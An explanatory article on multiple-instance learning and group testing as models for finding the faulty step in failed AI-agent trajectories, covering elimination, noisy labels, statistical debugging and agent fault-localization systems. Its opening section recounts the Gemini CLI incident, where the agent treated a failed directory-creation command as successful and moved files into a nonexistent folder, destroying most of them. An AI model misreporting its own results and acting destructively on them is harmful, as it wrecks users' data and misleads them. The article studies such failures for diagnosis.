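# Multiple-Instance Learning as a Model of Trajectories Labelled Bad as a Whole

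## How a failed trajectory becomes a bag of steps

Multiple-instance learning is a branch of machine learning for data in which labels apply to groups of items rather than to individual items. Each group is called a bag, and each item in it is an instance. The method grew out of drug research in the 1990s and later spread to images, documents and sound recordings. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through a sequence of actions. One attempt at a task is a trajectory, and each action, message or line of reasoning in it is a step. Whoever checks the result can usually tell that an attempt failed, but often can't tell which step caused the failure.

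In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, to rename a directory and move its contents into a new sub-directory. Going by the account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, the attempt breaks down into roughly six steps:

1. The agent reports that it cannot rename a directory while working inside it.
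2. It proposes to create the new directory first and move the files afterwards.
3. It runs the command that creates a directory. The command fails, so there is no new folder.
4. It treats the command as having worked.
5. It moves the files to the folder that is not there.
6. Attempts to reverse the moves fail.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. If the only record were a log of the six steps and the word "failed", the label would not identify which step was at fault. A careful reader of the log would probably blame step 4, though one could also blame step 5, which put files at risk without a backup.

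Labels this coarse are common because they are easy to obtain. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that execution results or automatic evaluators often reveal a failure, whereas finding the responsible step requires experts to annotate trajectories that may be hundreds of steps long. The benchmark τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, automatically gives each episode a single score. *SpeechGym* (2026), a paper on training voice agents, explains that the benchmark's evaluator replays the correct actions in a fresh environment and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. Depending on the task, it may also check that the agent's replies contained a required item, such as a confirmation number. The evaluator scores each check 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores, so an episode that fails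 any check gets 0.

### The standard assumption

To turn such logs into a learning problem, treat the trajectory as the bag and its steps as the instances. Write the trajectory as $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_T)$. Each step $s_t$ has a hidden label $y(s_t)$, which is 1 if the step is faulty and 0 if it is clean. The trajectory has a visible label $Y(\tau)$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The standard assumption is that a trajectory fails if and only if at least one of its steps is faulty:

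$$Y(\tau) = \max\{y(s_1), \ldots, y(s_T)\}$$

With labels of 0 and 1, the maximum is the same as a logical OR, and Foulds and Frank write it that way in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*. They let a bag contain the same instance more than once, which suits agents that repeat a command. In their terms, a failed trajectory is a "positive" bag and a successful one is a "negative" bag. This can confuse newcomers, because "positive" means only that the bag contains what we are looking for, which here is a fault.

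We learn much more about individual steps from a success than from a failure. If the maximum is 0, every term is 0, so every step is clean. If the maximum is 1, we know only that at least one step is faulty. For example, the steps of a six-step trajectory can be marked faulty or clean in $2^6 = 64$ ways. A success rules out all but one of these, while a failure rules out only the all-clean marking and leaves 63.

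Failures are therefore informative mainly in combination with successes. Suppose steps of the same kind always have the same label, and successful attempts contained steps of the same kinds as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 above. Then only step 4 can account for the failure. This method can rule out only the kinds of step that appear in successful attempts.

Foulds and Frank warn that swapping the two labels changes the meaning of the assumption. The swapped version fits an agent that searches many folders for one lost document. One good step is enough for success, so a failure means that every step missed, and a success doesn't show which step found the document. Anyone who applies the model has to decide first which version the task resembles.

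Under the standard assumption, "faulty" also has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A faulty step is one that makes the attempt fail whatever else happens in it, so a mistake that the agent repairs is not a fault. If Gemini CLI had listed the directory after step 4, noticed the missing folder and created it, the attempt could have succeeded, and step 4 would then have been clean under the formula.

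Some failures have no such step. Foulds and Frank give the example of sorting photographs into beaches, oceans and deserts. Sand alone suggests a desert and water alone suggests an ocean, so a photograph needs both to be identified as a beach. An agent can fail in the same way if it changes its working directory and later deletes everything in the current directory, though either step alone would have been harmless. Failures can also build up gradually. The τ²-bench evaluator gives zero to an episode that reaches its maximum number of steps, even if each step was sensible when the agent took it.

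### Molecules and their shapes

The term comes from *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997), a paper on predicting which molecules will work as drugs. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket, the binding site, on a much larger one. A small molecule can rotate some of its bonds, which lets it take many shapes. The number of candidate shapes grows roughly as $3^n$ with $n$ rotatable bonds, though only a fraction have low enough energy to matter. The molecule binds if at least one of its shapes binds. An experiment can establish that the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible.

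Dietterich and colleagues compare the task to that of a locksmith who has to work out what kind of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a whole key chain but refuses to point out the right key. The locksmith cannot try the keys in the door and has only their shapes to go on. Molecules that do not bind correspond to key chains from people who work elsewhere, whose keys do not open the room. These chains are useful because each one rules out every key on it.

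In the paper's notation, $f$ is the visible result for a molecule and $g$ is the hidden rule for a single shape, which the learner aims to recover. $f = 1$ exactly when $g = 1$ for at least one of the molecule's shapes. A candidate for $g$ is consistent with the data if it equals 0 for every shape of every inactive molecule and 1 for at least one shape of every active molecule. Dietterich and colleagues tried several algorithms on two data sets of 92 and 102 molecules, counting a molecule as active if human judges perceived a musky smell. The algorithm designed to identify the responsible shapes predicted 89% correctly, while algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shapes were responsible did very poorly.

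Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) soon used the same labelling rule to learn a simple description of a person from a series of images containing that person, and to select stocks.

When the model is applied to agents, the trajectory takes the place of the molecule and the steps take the place of its shapes. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a molecule's shapes are alternative versions of one object, while a trajectory's steps are parts of a whole. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) uses an earlier author's names for the two cases, "polymorphism" and "part-whole" ambiguity. The steps of a trajectory also influence one another. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that clicked wrongly at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then spent its steps on recovery attempts that also went astray. The standard assumption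 allows any number of those steps to be faulty but does not take their order into account. The order matters a great deal for debugging, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest step at which the mistake responsible for the failure occurs.

### Prediction, labelling and diagnosis

People who collect labelled trajectories may want to predict whether a new trajectory will fail, for instance to stop bad results from reaching users. They may instead want to label the individual steps of a trajectory that has already failed. Or they may want to name the faulty step type (a class of steps treated as alike), such as "moves files without checking that the destination exists", so that an engineer can forbid it.

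If a step's type determines whether it is faulty, then knowing exactly which types are faulty is enough to label every step and predict which trajectories fail. The reverse is not guaranteed, because a rule can predict failures accurately without identifying the faulty steps. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, aim only to classify bags, and they use a short example to explain why. If every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, then all bags are positive, and no number of them is enough to tell which instance is which. Similarly, suppose every recorded attempt by an agent both reads a configuration file and deletes a database, and every attempt failed. Always predicting failure would be correct on this record, but the record fits the rule that reading configuration files causes failure just as well as the true rule that deleting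 databases does.

High accuracy on steps does not guarantee high accuracy on trajectories either. Carbonneau and colleagues consider a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag. If successful trajectories have a hundred steps, each contains one false alarm, so the classifier gets every successful trajectory wrong despite being right about 99% of its steps. If each step instead has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a successful trajectory has no false alarms with probability $0.99^{100}$, or only about 37%.

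In failed trajectories, by contrast, one correct flag is enough to predict the failure, and the trajectory-level score stays the same however many other faulty steps the classifier misses or clean steps it flags. Carbonneau and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of algorithms and concluded that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances. In the musk experiment, Dietterich and colleagues wanted to learn a rule for shapes (the instances), but the judges had smelled whole molecules (the bags), so the 89% is a score for classifying molecules.

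### What to count as an instance

Whether a step is bad can depend on the state of the environment, so a step cannot always be labelled on its own, as we have done so far. In step 5 of the Gemini CLI example, a command that moves files into a folder is harmless if the folder exists and destructive if it does not, though the text of the command may be identical in both cases. If the instance is the step alone, the hidden label $y(s_t)$ is not a function of the instance, and the elimination argument above fails because a successful attempt containing the same command would wrongly clear the destructive step.

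In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built small simulated tasks around this difficulty. In one, an agent earns a reward for being in a treasure zone, but only if it has first collected a key from another zone. The recorded state includes the agent's position but not whether it has the key. Two visits to the same spot can therefore deserve different rewards, and a model that scores each step in isolation cannot distinguish them. The trajectory label in these tasks is a sum of rewards, not a maximum, but the problem of context is the same. Early and colleagues add a hidden state that accumulates information over the trajectory, and use it when scoring each step.

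This in effect makes each instance a step with its context, and there are other ways to supply that context. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) represents each step by a language model's internal activations while it generates the action, with the task and all earlier steps in its input. *PPGuide* (2026), a method for steering robots, cuts trajectories into chunks that pair observations with actions, and sorts the chunks by whether they are relevant to success, to failure or to neither.

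A more radical choice is to let the instance be the whole prefix, meaning the task together with all steps up to a given point. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make it for chains of reasoning. Once a chain contains an error, they argue, later steps inherit it, and it is no longer well defined whether such a step is correct taken by itself. Whether the prefix contains an error remains a clear question. Labels of this kind can only rise along the trajectory, because a prefix with an error in it still has the error after any extension:

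$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \geq y(\tau_{:t})$$

Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the prefix that ends with step $t$. The first prefix labelled 1 marks the first error. The standard assumption now holds by construction, provided the trajectory fails exactly when it contains an error. To keep the definition simple, Jia and colleagues set aside chains that correct themselves. The drawback is that the last prefix is the entire trajectory, so its label equals the trajectory label and a learner can predict every outcome from that prefix alone.

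A second drawback applies to context in general. The more of the history an instance includes, the better defined its label is, but the less often the instance recurs, and elimination depends on recurrence. The command that creates a directory appears in thousands of trajectories, so one success that contains it clears it in all of them. A prefix forty steps long will hardly ever appear twice, so clearing it clears nothing else unless the learner can treat similar prefixes as alike.

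### Learning to a given accuracy

Most theorems about how many trajectories a learner needs rely on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant (1984) introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable*. In the version Servedio (2025) gives in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the learner receives independent random examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it must produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. The number of examples this takes is the sample complexity.

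With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for instance, at least 99 in 100 training samples must lead to a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of new cases. When the examples are whole trajectories, the 5% is a share of trajectories, so a rule can meet that standard even if it identifies the wrong step as the bad one in every failed trajectory.

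## A known list of step types: what can be singled out, and after how many trajectories

In the simplest case, an agent's steps all belong to a short, known list of types, such as the commands its software accepts. If each type is either always faulty or always clean, and the standard assumption holds, the only unknown is which types are faulty. Order and repetition then make no difference, so a trajectory is completely described by its result and a yes-or-no entry for whether each type appears. The log below shows five attempts by an imaginary coding agent with six step types.

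| Attempt | Reads settings | Runs tests | Edits a file | Installs a package | Deletes without backup | Restarts the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | success |
| 2 | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – | failure |
| 3 | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | success |
| 4 | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | failure |
| 5 | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | failure |

Attempt 1 succeeded, so reading settings, running tests and editing files are not faulty. Attempt 3 rules out installing packages as well. Only deleting without a backup can then explain why attempt 2 failed, so that type is faulty. Restarting the server may or may not be faulty too. It occurred only in attempts 4 and 5, which would have failed anyway because of the deletions. One more attempt that restarts the server and deletes nothing would settle whether restarting is faulty.

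### What more trajectories cannot settle

Some doubts of this kind disappear as trajectories accumulate, and others never do. The faulty types are identifiable if no rival account of which types are faulty predicts the same trajectory labels with the same probabilities. Let $K$ be the set of faulty types, $L$ a rival set, and $S$ the set of types that occur in a random trajectory. The labels can never tell $K$ and $L$ apart if

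$$\Pr(S \cap K \neq \emptyset,\ S \cap L = \emptyset) + \Pr(S \cap K = \emptyset,\ S \cap L \neq \emptyset) = 0$$

The first term is the chance that a trajectory should fail according to $K$ but succeed according to $L$, and the second is the chance of the reverse. Identifiability therefore depends on which combinations of types the agent produces, and also on which rivals an engineer can rule out beforehand, for instance by knowing how many types are faulty.

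The most obvious obstacle is that labels can't distinguish step types that always occur together, like reading the configuration file and deleting the database in the earlier example. If the software runs a code formatter after every edit and at no other time, then "editing is faulty", "formatting is faulty" and "both are faulty" predict the same labels, however many trajectories are collected. Finding out which of the two to change requires observing one without the other, for example by switching the formatter off for a while.

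A one-way link can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent restarts the server only after deleting something, though it sometimes deletes without restarting. If deleting is faulty and restarting is clean, restarting still occurs only in failed trajectories, so elimination never clears it. If restarting is the only faulty type, deleting is cleared by the successful trajectories in which the agent deletes without restarting. Elimination can clear every clean type only if each has some chance of appearing in a successful trajectory, which is the coverage condition.

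A log with no successes is even worse if the number of faulty types is unknown, because the hypothesis that every type is faulty fits it perfectly and would still fit after a thousand more failures.

If we know that exactly one type is faulty, failures alone can identify it. The faulty type must occur in every failed trajectory, so any type missing from a failure is clean. In the log above, attempts 2, 4 and 5 have only deletion in common, so they would identify it without attempts 1 and 3. Methods that learn from failures alone need some extra information of this kind, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues draw from a language model's internal representations of the steps.

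### Counting trajectories for a list of 64 types

Identifiability leaves open how long an engineer has to wait. Suppose a list has 64 types, exactly one of them is faulty, and each type appears in a trajectory independently with probability $q$. A success clears every type that occurs in it, and a failure clears every type that doesn't. A wrong candidate thus survives a trajectory only if it and the faulty type were both present, which has probability $q^2$, or both absent, which has probability $(1-q)^2$. Over $m$ trajectories it survives with probability

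$$\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right)^m$$

There are 63 wrong candidates, so the expected number of survivors is 63 times this probability. A reasonable target is to keep that number below 0.05, which also keeps the probability that any wrong candidate survives below 5%. At $q = 0.5$, each trajectory removes half of the remaining wrong candidates on average, so 11 trajectories are enough. At $q = 0.1$, a wrong candidate survives each trajectory with probability 0.82, so 36 are needed.

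Any method needs at least 6 trajectories to tell 64 possibilities apart, because the labels of $m$ trajectories can come out in at most $2^m$ ways and $2^6 = 64$. When types are rare, the number needed is well above 6 because most labels are predictable. At $q = 0.1$, nine trajectories in ten succeed, and each label carries only about 0.47 bits of information instead of 1.

The few failures among those 36 trajectories are very informative. A wrong candidate has only a one-in-ten chance of being present in any given failure, so four failures alone would meet the target. Using only the successes would require 76 trajectories at $q = 0.1$ and 25 at $q = 0.5$.

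With several faulty types the shortcut is gone. A type's absence from a failure proves nothing, because a different faulty type may have caused it. If there are $k$ faulty types, a trajectory clears a given clean type only if it contains that type and none of the $k$ faulty ones. The probability of this is

$$q(1-q)^k$$

For $k = 3$ and $q = 0.25$, the chance that one trajectory clears a given clean type is about 0.105. With 61 clean types to clear, $61 \times (1 - 0.105)^m$ falls below 0.05 at $m = 64$. The lower bound also rises, though less steeply. There are 41,664 ways to choose three types out of 64, so at least 16 trajectories are necessary.

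With three faulty types, elimination needs the fewest trajectories at $q = 0.25$, since $q(1-q)^k$ is largest at $q = 1/(k+1)$. It takes 94 trajectories at $q = 0.1$, because a clean type seldom appears, and 111 at $q = 0.5$, because few trajectories succeed. An agent with many faulty types is much harder to diagnose. With ten at $q = 0.5$, only one trajectory in 1,024 succeeds, and meeting the same target takes about 14,300 trajectories.

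### Group testing

This problem is older than multiple-instance learning. In 1943, when the United States army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from many conscripts and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive one means that at least one person is infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea. Here, step types correspond to conscripts, a trajectory to a pool, and a failure to a positive test.

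The elimination used above is COMP, a standard algorithm in this field. It clears every item that appears in a negative test and declares all the others defective. When the labels are correct, it never misses a defective item, but it can declare a clean one defective, as it would with restarting the server in the five-attempt log. It always returns the largest set that fits the results, so if there are no successes, it returns the whole list.

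A refinement, DD (for "definite defectives"), adds the second inference used on the log. After striking out the cleared items, it looks for positive tests with only one item left and declares only those items defective. On the log, it would classify deletion as defective and restarting as clean. DD never classifies a clean item as defective, but it can miss a defective one. A third approach looks for the smallest set of defective items that fits the results, on the grounds that defects are rare. It is the most accurate of the three, but the search can become infeasible on long lists. In simulations with 500 items and 10 defectives, Aldridge and colleagues found that DD was not much worse than the smallest-set search, while the gap was more noticeable for COMP.

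This takes on the order of $k \log n$ tests for $n$ items and $k$ defectives, as long as defectives are rare. If each item joins each pool with probability $1/k$, a test clears a given clean item with probability $\frac{1}{k}(1 - \frac{1}{k})^k$, or about $1/(ek)$ for large $k$. After $T$ tests, roughly $n e^{-T/(ek)}$ clean items remain uncleared, which is small once $T$ exceeds $ek \ln n$. The counting argument gives a lower bound of $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ tests, or roughly $k \log_2 (n/k)$. Doubling the length of the list therefore adds only about $k$ tests to the lower bound and $1.9k$ to the number needed for elimination.

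These formulas hold in the limit of very long lists and can be inaccurate for short ones. For 64 types with three faulty, $ek \ln n$ is about 34. At $q = 0.25$, 34 trajectories would leave 1.4 clean types under suspicion on average. The direct calculation above gave 64 trajectories, not 34, for the 5% target.

Group testing also has terms for what can be identified from a fixed log. A collection of tests is separable if any two candidate sets of $k$ items would produce different results, which is identifiability for that collection. It is disjunct if, whichever $k$ items are defective, every other item appears in some test without any of them. Elimination then always gives the right answer. Disjunctness is demanding because it has to hold for every possible set of defectives. Aldridge and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of tests it requires, the smaller of $\frac{1}{2}(k+1)(k+2)$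 and $n$. For ten faulty types out of 64, the bound is 64, which is no better than testing each type separately. Accepting a small chance of error reduces the requirement to order $k \log n$.

The main difference from blood testing is that the laboratory decides who goes into each pool, while an agent chooses its own steps. If every type turns up five times as often as the ideal $1/k$, the elimination formula gives about 11 times as many tests. An engineer who could choose the step types in each trajectory would do much better. With one faulty type among 64, allowing only half of the remaining candidates each time would find it in exactly 6 attempts. But an agent without half its commands may fail because it lacks one it needs, and such a failure violates the standard assumption.

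### Types that usually occur together

Assuming that step types appear independently is optimistic, because agents often take certain steps together. An agent that edits a file will usually run the tests next, and one that searches the web will usually open a result. If one type in such a pair is faulty, only trajectories that contain one type without the other can show which. Under independence, a trajectory does so with probability $2q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.5$ this is half the time, and 5 trajectories are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

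Now suppose that only 2% of trajectories contain one of the two types without the other. The probability of seeing at least one such trajectory among $m$ is $1 - 0.98^m$, which first reaches 95% at $m = 149$. At 0.2%, it takes about 1,500 trajectories. Separating one such pair can therefore take more trajectories than sorting out all the other types on a list of 64. Even these counts assume that no other type is faulty, because a trajectory that fails for another reason doesn't help the engineer tell the pair apart.

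Logging more trajectories is therefore a poor way to distinguish two step types that an agent almost always takes together. Deliberate variation is faster. If an engineer can arrange for one type to occur without the other in half of the trajectories, 5 trajectories are again enough.

### When some labels are wrong

Strict elimination treats every recorded success as correct, so a single false one can permanently clear a faulty type. In the earlier case of three faulty types at $q = 0.25$, suppose the evaluator records 2% of failures as successes. A given faulty type is present in a quarter of the trajectories, so each trajectory has a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing it. Strict elimination therefore gets worse with more data, as the chance of wrongly clearing that type rises from 27% over 64 trajectories to 96% over 640.

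Errors in the other direction do much less harm. If the evaluator sometimes records a success as a failure but never the reverse, every recorded success is still genuine, so elimination remains valid but needs more tests. Aldridge and colleagues show that losing a fraction $\varphi$ of the successes this way multiplies the information gained per test by $1 - \varphi$, so a 10% loss calls for about 11% more tests.

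If both errors occur, a single successful trajectory can no longer clear a step type. The noisy version of COMP instead classifies each item by the share of its tests that came out positive. Suppose 5% of all labels are flipped at random in the same example. About 95% of the trajectories that contain a given faulty type will then be labelled "failure", compared with 57% of those that contain a given clean type. A threshold of 85% separates the two once each type has appeared often enough for its observed share to be stable. In one guarantee that Aldridge and colleagues quote, the number of tests grows as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of flipped labels. This means 23% more tests at $\rho = 0.05$ and nearly three times as many at $\rho = 0.2$.

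Correct labels can cause the same problem if a step type is only sometimes faulty. An agent may repair the damage from a bad command in one attempt but not in the next, so the command also appears in successful trajectories. Strict elimination would rule out the command as a cause of failure after the first successful repair. This closely resembles the dilution model in group testing, where each defective item in a pool goes undetected with some fixed probability.

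### Finding bugs from passing and failing runs

Programmers faced all of this when they began collecting reports from software in use. Liblit's lecture slides, *Statistical Debugging*, give an example in which strict elimination leaves only two candidates. The monitoring software kept 1,710 counters, three for each of 570 function calls in a program. Of these, 1,569 stayed at zero in every run, and 139 of the other 141 rose above zero in at least one successful run. The remaining two recorded a file-existence check returning a positive value and a line-reading function returning zero. But Liblit adds that the method fails in general, since a program doesn't always crash when it should and different crashes have different causes.

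Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, replaced elimination with scores. Each run of a program produces one bit for success or failure, plus one bit for each of up to several hundred thousand predicates, which are simple conditions such as "this function returned a negative number". A predicate's bit is 1 if the monitor saw the condition hold at least once. A run is therefore a bag, and the predicates play the part of step types. If $F(P)$ failed runs and $S(P)$ successful runs have predicate $P$ true, the basic score is

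$$\text{Failure}(P) = \frac{F(P)}{S(P) + F(P)}$$

A high score doesn't show that a predicate causes failure. Liblit and colleagues give the example of a program that tests whether a pointer is null, sets a variable $x$ to zero if it is, and then crashes when it uses the pointer. The condition "$x$ is zero" holds at that point only in runs that go on to crash, so it gets the maximum score of 1 even though it doesn't cause the crash. This is another case of the one-way link, in which a clean type occurs only in trajectories that also contain a faulty one. Agents produce such types too, such as an apology that comes only after something has gone wrong.

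Liblit and colleagues avoid the problem by using information that a plain bag doesn't contain. They also compute the failure rate among all runs that reached the point where the program checks the predicate, whether or not it was true, and subtract this from the first score. For "$x$ is zero" both rates are 1, so the difference is 0 and the predicate is discarded. For the pointer test the difference is positive, since runs that reach the test with a valid pointer may well succeed.

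Liblit and colleagues rank the surviving predicates by combining how specific each one is to failure with how many failures it covers, because neither measure is enough alone. In one program, the predicate true in the most failed runs (5,045) was also true in 22,554 successful ones. The predicate with the largest difference between the two rates was true in only 23 failed runs and no successful ones. The method adds the top predicate to the list of suspects, discards all the runs in which it was true, and repeats the ranking on the rest. This lets the causes of rarer failures rise to the top and removes most of the predicates that nearly duplicate the one just chosen.

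The researchers tried the method on five programs, with about 32,000 runs of each. For the music player Rhythmbox, it reduced 857,384 predicates to 15. They had planted nine bugs in the plagiarism detector MOSS, so its results could be checked against known answers. The first eight predicates on the resulting list covered all seven bugs that made runs fail, one of them twice. Of the other two bugs, one never occurred, and the second occurred but never caused a crash or a wrong output. Under the standard assumption, the second counts as clean, so the method was right to leave it out.

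The number of runs needed depended mostly on how rare the bug was. Liblit and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40 failed runs in which the right predicate was true were enough to isolate any of the bugs. For a common bug, this took a few hundred runs in total. One bug in the image program EXIF caused only 21 failures in 33,000 runs, and isolating it took 21,000 runs.

The experiments also show what happens when the list of types is incomplete. With the help of the predicates, finding and verifying each of three unknown bugs in EXIF took less than twenty minutes, but two bugs in Rhythmbox took several hours each. The Rhythmbox bugs violated rules about data structures in memory. None of the predicates described these violations directly, so the method could at best identify conditions that tended to occur with the fault.

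### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Software engineers call this family of methods spectrum-based fault localization, and they have several formulas for how suspicious a program component is. A popular one is the Ochiai score. If a component occurs in $f$ failed runs and $s$ successful runs, and there are $F$ failed runs in total, its score is

$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+s)}}$$

In the five-attempt log, deletion scores 1, restarting the server 0.82, reading settings and editing files 0.67 each, installing packages 0.41, and running tests 0. The order is sensible, but the scores rule out only running tests. This caution is useful if some labels may be wrong.

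*Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, lists comparing successful and failed trajectories in this way as an established class of methods for finding why an agent failed. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, seem to have been the first to apply it to language-model agents that work together. Their system, FAMAS, starts from one failed trajectory and runs the same task another 20 times. Agents describe the same action in different words each time, so there is no list of step types to start from. A language model breaks every log into triples of agent, action and resulting state, and groups the triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each triple with a formula from the same family as Ochiai's, adjusted for how often an action recurs and how active each agent is.

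Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed trajectories in which human experts had marked the agent and the action responsible. FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.4%. Picking at random finds the right action 14.4% of the time, and the plain Ochiai score finds it 21.7% of the time. The best of several methods that ask a language model, here GPT-4o, to find the mistake reached 19.7%, even when given the correct answer to the task. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

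The Tarantula score did much worse than chance, finding the right action in 2.2% of cases. It compares the share of failed runs that contain an action with the share of successful runs that contain it. Ge and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to this reliance on successes, because some tasks fail on every run. Ties probably contributed too, since the formula gives its maximum score to any action that occurs in at least one failure and no success, and the test counted a tie for first place as a miss. When there are no successes, the Ochiai score still ranks actions higher if they occur in more of the failures. That is appropriate if there is a single fault, although it also gives high scores to routine actions such as making a plan.

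More runs helped only a little. FAMAS found the right action in an average of 46 of the 184 cases with 5 repeats and 54 with 20, which suggests that a shortage of trajectories was not the main obstacle. A likely reason is that repeated runs of one task by the same agents are very similar, so the suspicious actions usually appear in the same runs. The repeats are also slow. Diagnosing a single failure took 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent rerunning the task and sorting the logs into types.

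A year later, the same group (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addressed successful runs that contain mistakes in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*. They point out that agents often repair their own errors, so treating every action in a successful run as harmless would miss the actions that cause failures in other runs. Their system, SkillMorph, uses a language model to examine the steps just before and after each action in a successful run. If the action introduced an error that the agent later repaired, the run counts as evidence against the action. This replaces part of the trajectory-level label with judgements about single steps, but these judgements are narrower than deciding which step ruined an entire attempt.

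SkillMorph runs each task only three times per round and compensates by pooling the counts across related tasks. An action becomes less suspicious if it is common in the successes of other tasks and more suspicious if it recurs in the failures of many tasks. The system then traces the ten most suspicious actions to the written instructions the agent was following and revises those instructions. On a benchmark of 49 sets of instructions for software engineering, the share of successful attempts at unseen tasks rose from 75.4% to 92.2%, compared with 89.4% for the best of four rival methods. These figures measure whether the new instructions work. They support the choice of suspicious actions only indirectly, because a good revision can improve an agent even if the action that prompted it was harmless.

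## Independent steps: Blum and Kalai's reduction to noisy labels

Strict elimination relies on step types that recur, but many agents have no fixed list of step types. A coding agent can write an unlimited number of different commands, and one that runs for 41.7 seconds may never occur twice. To judge steps that appear in no log, a learner needs a general rule. Suppose a server cuts the connection and loses all work whenever a command runs longer than some unrecorded limit. Each candidate rule then has the form "a step is faulty if it runs for more than $N$ seconds", for some value of $N$. A set of candidate rules like this is called a concept class.

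Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved that any concept class that is PAC-learnable from examples with one-sided random noise is also PAC-learnable from bags. The theorem assumes that every step of every trajectory is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so an agent's earlier steps have no effect on its later ones.

One-sided noise means that clean steps are sometimes labelled "bad", but faulty steps are never labelled "good". The noise is random if every clean step has the same chance of a wrong label, whatever the other labels are. In Sabato and Tishby's version of the theorem, if an algorithm for the noisy examples runs in polynomial time, so does the one for learning from bags, even as the number of steps per trajectory grows.

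### One random step from each trajectory

The proof turns the bags into a list of single steps with unreliable labels. The learner picks one step at random from each trajectory and gives it the trajectory's label. It then passes the list to an algorithm that tolerates one-sided noise.

A faulty step always gets the label "bad", because any trajectory that contains it fails. A clean step gets that label only if at least one of the other steps in its trajectory is faulty. With $r$ steps per trajectory and a fault rate of $p$, this happens with probability

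$$\eta = 1 - (1-p)^{r-1}$$

*Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) shows that this rate is the same for every clean step, because the other $r-1$ steps do not depend on the one the learner picked. If $p$ is below 1, so is $\eta$, and every clean step has some chance of appearing in a successful trajectory. Independence therefore guarantees the coverage condition, which could fail in the previous section.

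With 10 steps and a 5% fault rate, $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%, of trajectories succeed and 40.1% fail. A clean step is labelled bad with probability $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37.0%. Out of 1,000 steps drawn this way, about 50 are faulty, and all of them are labelled bad. Of the 950 clean steps, about 351 are labelled bad and 599 good. So only about 50 of the 401 steps labelled bad, or 12.5%, are faulty.

The learner discards nine of the ten steps in each trajectory because the definition of random noise requires label errors to be independent, and steps from the same trajectory share a label. If only one step in a failed trajectory is faulty, copying the label to all ten would produce nine wrong labels at once.

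Although seven in eight "bad" labels are wrong, the learner can still find the rule, because every "good" label is right. One suitable method, minimum one-sided disagreement, considers only rules that classify every step labelled good as clean, and chooses the one that flags the most steps labelled bad. If there is a fixed list of step types and any combination of them may be faulty, this method is the same as strict elimination. In the server example, it sets $N$ to the longest running time of any step labelled good. If a 48-second step is labelled good, the rule therefore treats every shorter command as clean, including those that have never occurred.

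Simon showed in *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* that no other method can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a logarithmic factor. Searching for the best rule is often computationally hard, but Simon found efficient versions of the method for some simple classes.

The theorem's scope depends on which classes are learnable with one-sided noise. Blum and Kalai include every class that is learnable when random errors affect both labels, and some others such as parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen yes-or-no features are present. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, make the broader claim that one-sided noise is manageable for every class known to be efficiently PAC-learnable, although nobody had proved that PAC-learnability implies this in general. *Learning Neural Networks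 with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) describes algorithms for learning with one-sided noise as unknown even for some simple classes. Both statements can be true if those simple classes are also hard to learn from perfect labels.

Halfspaces show how much independence can help. A halfspace adds up weighted features of a step and flags the step if the total passes a threshold. Diochnos and colleagues prove that deciding whether any halfspace fits a given set of labelled bags is NP-complete, even with only three instances per bag. When the instances are independent, however, Blum and Kalai's theorem gives an efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces.

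### Longer trajectories

If the fault rate stays at 5% but the task takes 100 steps, about 99.4% of trajectories fail, and a clean step appears in a success only once in about 160 draws. Nearly all the information is then in the rare successes, because the label "bad" raises the probability that a step is faulty only from 5% to 5.03%.

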